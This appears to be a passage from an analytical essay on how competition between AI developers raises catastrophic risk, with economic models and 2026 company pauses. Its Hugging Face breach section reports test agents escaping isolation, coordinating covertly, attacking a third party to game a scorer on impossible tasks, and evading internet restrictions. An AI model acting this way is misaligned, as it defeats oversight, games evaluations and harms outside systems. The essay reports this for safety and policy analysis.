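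Short testing makes flawed releases four times as common because it misses more of the flaws that models already have. If no models had flaws, no flawed models would be released, however short the testing.

The difference grows over many releases. If developers build ten models in a year, the chance that at least one flawed model gets out is about 10% with long testing and 34% with short testing. It also grows if haste weakens more than one check. Suppose that safeguards prevent harm from 95% of flawed releases when staff have time to build them properly, and from 90% when they don't. The share of releases that cause harm then rises eightfold, from 0.05% to 0.4%.

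The example also shows why it is hard to blame any particular failure on haste. If long tests catch every flaw that short tests catch, then one in four of the flawed models released after short tests would have passed long tests too.

### How haste affects different kinds of catastrophe

In a misuse catastrophe, someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Competition raises this risk mainly by weakening safeguards, because developers who rush testing can miss a dangerous ability and so not build a filter for it. Competition can also lead a developer that is behind to release an open-weight model to win users, and anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards. But the attacker's intent doesn't come from competition, and the dangerous ability often comes from the same progress that makes the model useful.

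Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people operating it and they can't stop it. Haste may create the flaw that causes this. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful results, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Checking the tasks takes time, so a hurried developer will probably miss more mistakes. It may also neglect to isolate and monitor the model. Delaying the public release doesn't remove this danger if the company keeps running the model internally.

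A race makes model theft more likely. Developers in a hurry have weaker security, because security is slow and expensive to improve, and rivals have a stronger motive to steal, because a stolen model saves them the time and cost of catching up. Whoever steals a model may run it without any of the developer's safeguards.

Military escalation could begin when an AI system mistakes an exercise for an attack. The main safeguard is a person with enough time to check, and competition for speed removes that time. Longer testing would help less here than with the other dangers, because two systems that each work as designed could still react to each other faster than either government could follow.

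### Structural risk

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called this kind of influence structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). People usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, which both focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked what conditions had made that step likely. One of their examples is the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its developers had disabled emergency braking during self-driving. A structural analysis would look beyond whether that was a technical mistake and examine the pressures that led the company to accept the risk.

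In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside list the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophic risk. The others are malicious use, organisational failures and "rogue" AIs that escape human control. These are causes, and a disaster can have several, so a race need not lead to its own separate kind of disaster. In one of their examples, a company under competitive pressure spends less on information security, its model leaks, and someone malicious gets hold of it.

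The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. It treats the pressure to put speed ahead of safety as one reason these risks are hard to manage.

Someone who estimates the total danger by adding 2% for misuse, 2% for loss of control and another 2% for "the race" has probably counted some disasters twice. A race should instead raise the estimates for misuse and loss of control.

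### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer by itself.) OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it deliberately reduced the models' safeguards because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. OpenAI relied on isolation from the internet to contain the models.

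The agents got past the isolation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not realise this until a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The damage disclosed at the time was limited, according to Scientific American.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour over six days at its offices. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack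 on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and unethical.

In its technical report, OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing their surroundings, and that such behaviour became more common during training.

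OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that it could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

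### Did competition cause it?

The most direct evidence of haste is a New York Times article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). It reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The reporters saw messages containing the warning, but their account of what happened next relies at least partly on anonymous employees.

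Companies may time a release to suit their budgets or investors rather than to respond to rivals. The critic Gary Marcus (2026) made the connection to rivals in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, writing that OpenAI had "raced ahead", but he was commenting on the same newspaper article.

Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure", though he was judging from outside the company. He also told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the models had simply become more capable. Both statements could be true, but if normal precautions are no longer enough, a company in no hurry could have had the same accident.

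Other explanations concern OpenAI itself. David Robinson, who worked there for more than three years, blames a culture that fixes problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But he also said the company was moving so fast that changing the culture from inside was nearly impossible, so haste may be part of his explanation too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Times that this was "in some sense" an OpenAI-specific problem of bad security and sloppy training.

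Frenkel and colleagues note that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. Competitive pressure could explain this, but so could the technology they share, and there is no frontier developer outside the race to compare them with. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* argues that OpenAI's recklessness is probably connected to its falling behind Anthropic. This is an inference from timing, and the experiments with human players provided only weak evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks.

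OpenAI's description of the gap in its monitoring fits an oversight at least as well as a rush. The company had concentrated on monitoring the models its employees used for programming and had paid less attention to research and testing. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model with no release date, although a hurried schedule for other models could have left the shared test systems poorly monitored. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its response and how the behaviour arose in training.

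The evidence is therefore fairly good that OpenAI put speed ahead of better monitoring, but weaker that it did so because of its rivals. No public evidence shows that rushing caused the models to learn to cheat.

It is also uncertain whether more time would have prevented the breach. OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It expanded that monitoring within about six weeks of the breach, so a fairly short delay might have been enough. But after the breach, its engineers knew what to look for. An earlier alarm might also have made no difference, since staff had investigated the alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

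### What follows for policy

If all of OpenAI's rivals had closed in June 2026, its agents would still have faced impossible tasks and tended to cheat. Pauses like those OpenAI announced after the breach give people time to correct such faults but don't in themselves correct them. Stronger isolation isn't a complete answer either, since researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

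Governments therefore have reason to support technical safety work whether or not they can slow a race. In the invented example, replacing short tests with long ones cuts flawed releases from 4% to 1%. Halving the number of flaws while keeping the tests short cuts flawed releases to 2%, and doing both cuts them to 0.5%.

A developer without rivals can also misjudge the danger. Suppose it believes only 1% of its models are flawed when the true figure is 10%. It will expect long testing to prevent a flawed release only 0.3% of the time and may decide that this isn't worth months of delay. If so, it will release flawed models as often as a company in a race. Outside testing could correct the developer's estimate, which a lack of competitors would not do.

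Unlike most single safeguards, reducing competitive pressure can lower several risks at once. A filter against biological misuse, for example, does not prevent theft of the model. With two extra months before a release, a developer could improve its filters, repair its security and investigate strange behaviour in its models. But it might also spend that time making the model more capable. A rule that only delays releases is therefore less dependable than one that also specifies what must happen before a release.

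### What would count against the claim

Competition doesn't explain an AI company's behavior if it could explain the opposite behavior just as well. For example, someone could say that a company that tests a model for a week is racing to release it, and that a company that tests for six months is competing for a reputation for safety.

The claim that a race raises risk is useful only if it means that competition shortens or weakens particular checks, and that better checks would have caught real dangers. Either part could be false.

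Competition would matter little if developers tested just as briefly when no rival was close. Researchers could check this by comparing models released soon after a rival's launch with models released in quieter months. If the models released under pressure had been tested as much and showed no more faults afterwards, that would be strong evidence against the claim that competition raises risk. But companies publish too little about how long and how thoroughly they test for anyone to make this comparison properly.

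Haste would also matter little if long tests found few flaws that short ones missed. In the invented example, if short tests caught 88% of flaws instead of 60%, flawed releases would rise only from 1% to 1.2%. Developers could measure how much longer testing adds by continuing to test a model after its release and recording what they find each week.

Some evidence suggests that competition doesn't determine everything. For example, Gray Swan's tracker shows wide gaps between companies under similar pressure.

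OpenAI's internal planning documents could largely settle whether the Hugging Face breach is a good example of race dynamics. It would be a poor example if they showed that OpenAI had chosen its release dates without considering rivals, or that projects with no deadline were monitored just as poorly. Evidence that executives had rejected a specific improvement because a competitor was about to launch would make it a much better one.

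## What one company's restraint achieves

A company can slow down even if its rivals don't. How much safer this makes everyone depends on how much of the danger comes from that company's own models and on how its rivals react. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked this out for three imaginary companies. There are also real examples from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or postponed part of their work.

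### Three companies and a prize

Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

A company that does more research reaches the second milestone sooner, but with less safety knowledge. Running a powerful AI is dangerous, and so is each move to a stronger AI that nobody yet understands. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three.

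If there is no catastrophe, one company wins commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a company's chances. For example, a company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

Suppose one of these companies considers taking a month longer.

- The delay costs it about 2.75% of its expected value. It loses 0.25% because its profits arrive later and 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize.
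- The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but this benefits all three companies equally, so the company that waits receives only a third of the benefit.

The company will therefore wait only if the total benefit is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The two-thirds that it ignores is the hazard externality. Under a common rule that delays all three companies by a month, nobody loses ground in the contest and the whole benefit counts, so 0.25% is enough. Gan's calculations show what companies would choose in each case:

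| Situation | Benefit needed to justify a month's delay | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts the full danger of its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No advantage in arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

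Ending the contest would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. But if each company first took the full danger of its own research into account, the chance would fall to 33%, and ending the contest would account for only 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains by hurrying, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

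The common rule in the table is close to a halt. Companies still reach the second milestone because Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months regardless of what they do. After 69 months they have about 2,900 times as much, so even 0.06% of it is more than all the compute they started with. Investors might not pay for this growth if the models were barely improving. Gan also considers a milder rule that delays the second milestone by at most a year. Companies would then use 7.7% of their compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

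### When only one company slows down

Gan then has one company restrain itself while the other two choose whatever is best for them. The last column compares the resulting fall in risk with the fall if all three had adopted the same limit:

| Research share of the restrained company | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's gain |
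|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the improvement comes from the careful company's own models. In the first row, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to about 61% even if the rivals had stayed at 50%. Their partial slowdown reduces it by only about four more points.

Rivals might not slow down at all. When a competitor drops back, each remaining company is more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But moving further ahead may also become more valuable to it. In the model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each company is worth without it. With three companies, the prize must be more than three times that value. Gan assumes that it is exactly three times, so a small act of restraint has no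 effect on the others. With four, it must be more than eight times that value, and rivals speed up if it is less.

A promise by all three companies to slow down would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing companies would also raise their research share to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to lower risk without slowing the race.

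The race in the model also slows if every company publishes its capability findings immediately, because then nobody can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Both figures are the group's judgements, not estimates from data. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then calculated how valuable a head start must be for that to be their best choice. The model can't show that real companies are racing this hard, but it offers an explanation if they are.

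Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Racing companies still accept a month's delay only if its benefit is about seven times what the common rule requires. But the contest now explains only 44% of that difference on average, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

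The model no longer fits if the chance is below about 12%. Companies would then spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize, because waiting postpones their profits and they ignore most of the danger to others. Surveys of AI researchers give median chances of 5% to 10%, below this limit, although Gan argues that the chance should be higher in a full-speed race than in general. The model also doesn't fit if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months.

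A common rule can reduce the danger more than one company's restraint can, whatever the exact numbers are. If three companies each create about a third of the danger, one of them can remove little more than its own third unless the others follow.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Anthropic held back a model, Mythos, before the summer's accidents. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

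OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused its newest models' pre-release reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It still began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had added monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes and pauses a model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

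Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks. Its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Anthropic probably lost some sales as a result, although its revenue still grew quickly that quarter.

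Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether. Both had adopted the milder word "pacing" and signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter could help in a coordination problem, but it would not be enough in Gan's model.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the fullest case for slowing down that the head of a frontier developer had made. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents would have been far more dangerous with greater abilities. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models can teach them a lot, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But by pacing he did not mean halting training. Anthropic's only immediate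 step was to promise outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

OpenAI paused again in late September, halting training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

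On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up more than it would have by pausing between projects, because it had already built the model. But customers didn't wait long for another one, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later.

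### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and make it behave as intended more reliably, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

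Anthropic continued smaller research projects while it delayed pretraining its next model by more than six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began a trial in which it won't use a new frontier model for capability research until 14 days after training, though safety and security researchers can use the model during that time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

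Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is small compared with the delays in Gan's model. Even the mildest restraint in the table, cutting research to 10% of compute, would delay a company's second milestone by about ten months. Cutting research from 50% of compute to about 38% would delay it by six weeks.

The real effect may be smaller still, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. He expected the 14-day wait to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project,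 which supplied Gan's inputs, so his estimate is not independent support for Gan's results.

METR, the organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

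OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should have to show adequate safeguards before moving past each successive level of capability. It also promised to publish a measure of its models' progress. The statement described the September pause, but press accounts of it mention no new delay, while accounts of Anthropic's statement do. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep cautious companies from being "at a competitive disadvantage".

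### Did rivals slow down too?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work within weeks of each other. Both were responding to agents that had broken out of tests, and each would have had reason to act even if the other had carried on, so the timing doesn't show that one slowed because the other had.

Anthropic's postponement is a slightly better test because investors, and therefore rivals, could read about it in advance. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's main rivals kept releasing new models over the next four weeks, although a reaction might take months to appear. Anthropic also released new models in those weeks, but it kept some newer ones from general release until it could detect misuse better.

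Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI followed Anthropic in making a less demanding commitment, which was to give outside evaluators access. He adds that neither company has fully delivered this access, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one company's safety practices can spread to others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This might persuade a rival to admit evaluators. It is less likely to persuade one to delay a model, because slower progress could put off other recruits and customers. Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic has most influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz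 thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

Companies can restrain themselves under intense competition. OpenAI gave up a finished model and Anthropic kept Mythos back for four months, and neither collapsed. But most of the pauses followed accidents, lasted weeks and left other research running. A company that stops after an accident may mainly be trying to avoid another one, so its pause is weak evidence that it would slow down before the first. The Mythos and November delays are better evidence, because no accident forced them.

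### Caution or self-interest?

Some critics think the calls for restraint serve Anthropic's business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", which means shaping the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for people who wanted faster development. He judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. The economist Alex Tabarrok also disputes the charge, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He says regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas politicians are debating AI in public, before voters who distrust the industry.

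Amodei wants strict rules only for frontier developers, which would exempt most start-ups. The rules would still make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier, where Anthropic already is. But OpenAI and Google would face the same costs as Anthropic, so the proposal doesn't give it an obvious advantage over them.

The November announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in a listing that raised about $81 billion. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches argues that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but also notes that a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the rise came from the essay. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay before the listing, as a risk to its business, and that disclosure was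 unlikely to promote the shares. Announcing the delay again after the listing, this time as a safety measure, could still have helped the company's reputation.

Motives matter less than whether the delay was real and how much it achieved, because a delay gives safety researchers the same amount of time whether it is selfish or sincere. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches points out, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators with full access could check the dates and whether the reassigned staff really stopped working on capabilities.

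### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

One company can do little alone, but competition law makes it risky for several to slow down together. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, because such agreements tend to leave customers with higher prices or worse products. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone their next models, a court might see three competitors withholding a better product, even if they did it for safety.

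Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company that delays a model by itself doesn't have this legal difficulty, which may be one reason the pauses of 2026 were separate decisions.

The law is more lenient towards some kinds of cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. Companies could probably defend a shared testing method more easily than a shared limit on research. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in October that the regular meetings on safety standards planned under the White House accord might raise competition concerns.

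Gan thinks the law should distinguish between agreements on the pace of research and agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Under a common rule, companies would use less compute for research and more to serve customers, who would get more service from existing AI models but wait longer for better ones. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Companies could also use safety talks as cover for an agreement that mainly protected their profits.

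A law that bound every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary, but either would need a way to catch cheating. If all the companies slow down equally, none loses its place, but one that secretly speeds up gains as much of a lead as it would have before. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

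## When information about rivals slows a race and when it speeds it up

Better information about rivals calms a race in some formal models, but in others competitors take more risks once they know more about each other. Information can have a calming effect because a company that can't see what its rivals are doing has to guess, and if it guesses that they are cheating, it has little reason to hold back.

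### Why ignorance can be safer

In the basic Armstrong model, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
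| Only their own | 33% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 35% |

As before, µ is the highest capability a team can have, and e is enmity. The first column describes bitter rivals whose capabilities can differ widely, and the second describes fairly friendly teams whose capabilities are similar.

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Such a team expects to win half the time, so it has a lot to lose if its own AI is unsafe, whereas a team that knows it is weak expects to lose unless it takes risks.

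When two teams each know only their own capability, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. In the first column, a team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution, and one with a capability of 1 takes half of them. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages about 1.33, so its AI works about 67% of the time.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose enmity is 1, meaning a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.5, which would give it almost a 50% chance of success. So the leader has to cut its safety as well. It can stop at 0.3, because the second team would then have to drop every precaution to win, and would gain nothing by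 doing so.

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Bitter rivals who learn they are 0.05 apart have a 95% chance of disaster. If they learn they are at least 1 apart, there is no danger, because the second team can't catch up by being careless. In the first column, the lead is smaller than 1 in three-quarters of races.

Lower enmity reverses the order in the second column. A lead of 0.2 is now enough for complete safety, and 36% of races have a lead that large. If the teams know only their own capabilities, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of just 42%, because it doesn't know when its rival is far behind.

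When each team knows only its own capability, adding competitors can also lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it as usual. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

These results would be hard to turn into policy. Developers know a good deal about their own capabilities and can test each other's released models, so they can't be kept completely ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing when enmity and µ are low and more secrecy when either is higher, but they note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Such a team can use information to judge whether cutting corners is worth the risk, but not to agree with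 a rival to slow down together.

### How luck changes the result

The team with the highest score always wins in the Armstrong model, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still make the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is:

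1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each competitor has an equal chance of winning. As m grows, the model approaches the Armstrong model.

Decisiveness matters most when two states know they are equally capable. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by mx/4. Each extra win is worth es, where s is the safety level of both states. But the state would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut costs it x/2. The gain and the cost are equal when s = 2/(me), which gives these values for bitter rivals with an enmity of 1:

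| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level two equal rivals choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% |
| 6 | 65% | 33% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

Learning that a rival is close is dangerous only if a small lead is likely to decide the race. When luck matters more, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, even against an equally capable rival.

In this model, public information leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut their safety if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, where µ = 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. Enmity must also be high. The second column of the Armstrong table describes a race without luck, yet public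 information is still much safer than private information there.

One of their extensions addresses a weakness of the Armstrong model, which assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Suppose enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. If each state would choose a safety level of 0.6 when only the winner's precautions matter, each will choose 0.3 when both states' precautions matter equally.

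Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much faster the work would go with extra effort, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible and could forecast how long building one would take. Research became secret, and spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4% of American economic output by 1944.

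This suggests that developers should share information about their progress early in a race and be more cautious about sharing it later. But it is hard to know which stage AI has reached. The small, short leads on Epoch AI's index don't look decisive, but a lead that let a developer automate its research first could be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can increase the danger, because states will cut corners if they believe a small lead matters, even if it doesn't.

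They support the model with four historical cases. For example, the Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States, which turned out to be close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and the countries also differed in many other ways.

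### Seeing a rival stop

A developer considering slowing down may care less about its rival's capabilities than about whether the rival will slow down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies and examine how quickly each learns that the other has stopped for good. While either company continues, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from their existing technology.

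If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit, even for a company whose rival has stopped. A company can stop there without being left behind, because it knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. Disaster may still strike before the companies reach this limit, which is usually further on than the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

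Slow detection can remove the limit. A company that stops then loses customers for a time to a rival that is still advancing, while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither company wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. They might still stop together, but nothing forces them to.

One of the paper's examples shows how long the delay has to be. Its unit of time is arbitrary, but suppose it is a year. Companies that raced without stopping would then last an average of one year before a disaster. The value of each outcome to a company, in years of its current profit, is:

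- 10 if both companies stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does

Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival takes less than 15 years, on average, to notice. A disaster will probably happen well before then, but stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a 6% chance that the rival notices in time is enough. When the danger is lower, the rival has to notice sooner. If disasters happened at a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, the limit would be seven years.

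A smaller problem remains even when detection is fast, because each company would prefer to stop second and advance a little further while its rival stands still. This advantage lasts only until the company learns that its rival has stopped, so faster detection leaves less to gain by holding out. In the model, halving the detection delay roughly halves the expected distance that companies go past the limit.

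### When faster detection makes matters worse

The companies in these examples know that their rival is rational and will stop if it sees them stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. A government might worry that a foreign leader is this type, or one chief executive might worry that another is.

Rational companies can stop racing in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope the other will follow when it finds out. Faster detection makes it easier for one company to stop first, because the other will follow sooner. But it makes an agreed stop harder, because each company is tempted to break the agreement and keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

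Suppose each company in the same example thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The paper's formulas then give these values, in years of current profit. Racing until disaster is worth 1.18 in every row.

| Average time to detect a stop | Stop at the agreed time | Break the agreement and wait for proof | Stop first while the rival waits for proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
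| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | An agreement can hold |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Both race until disaster |
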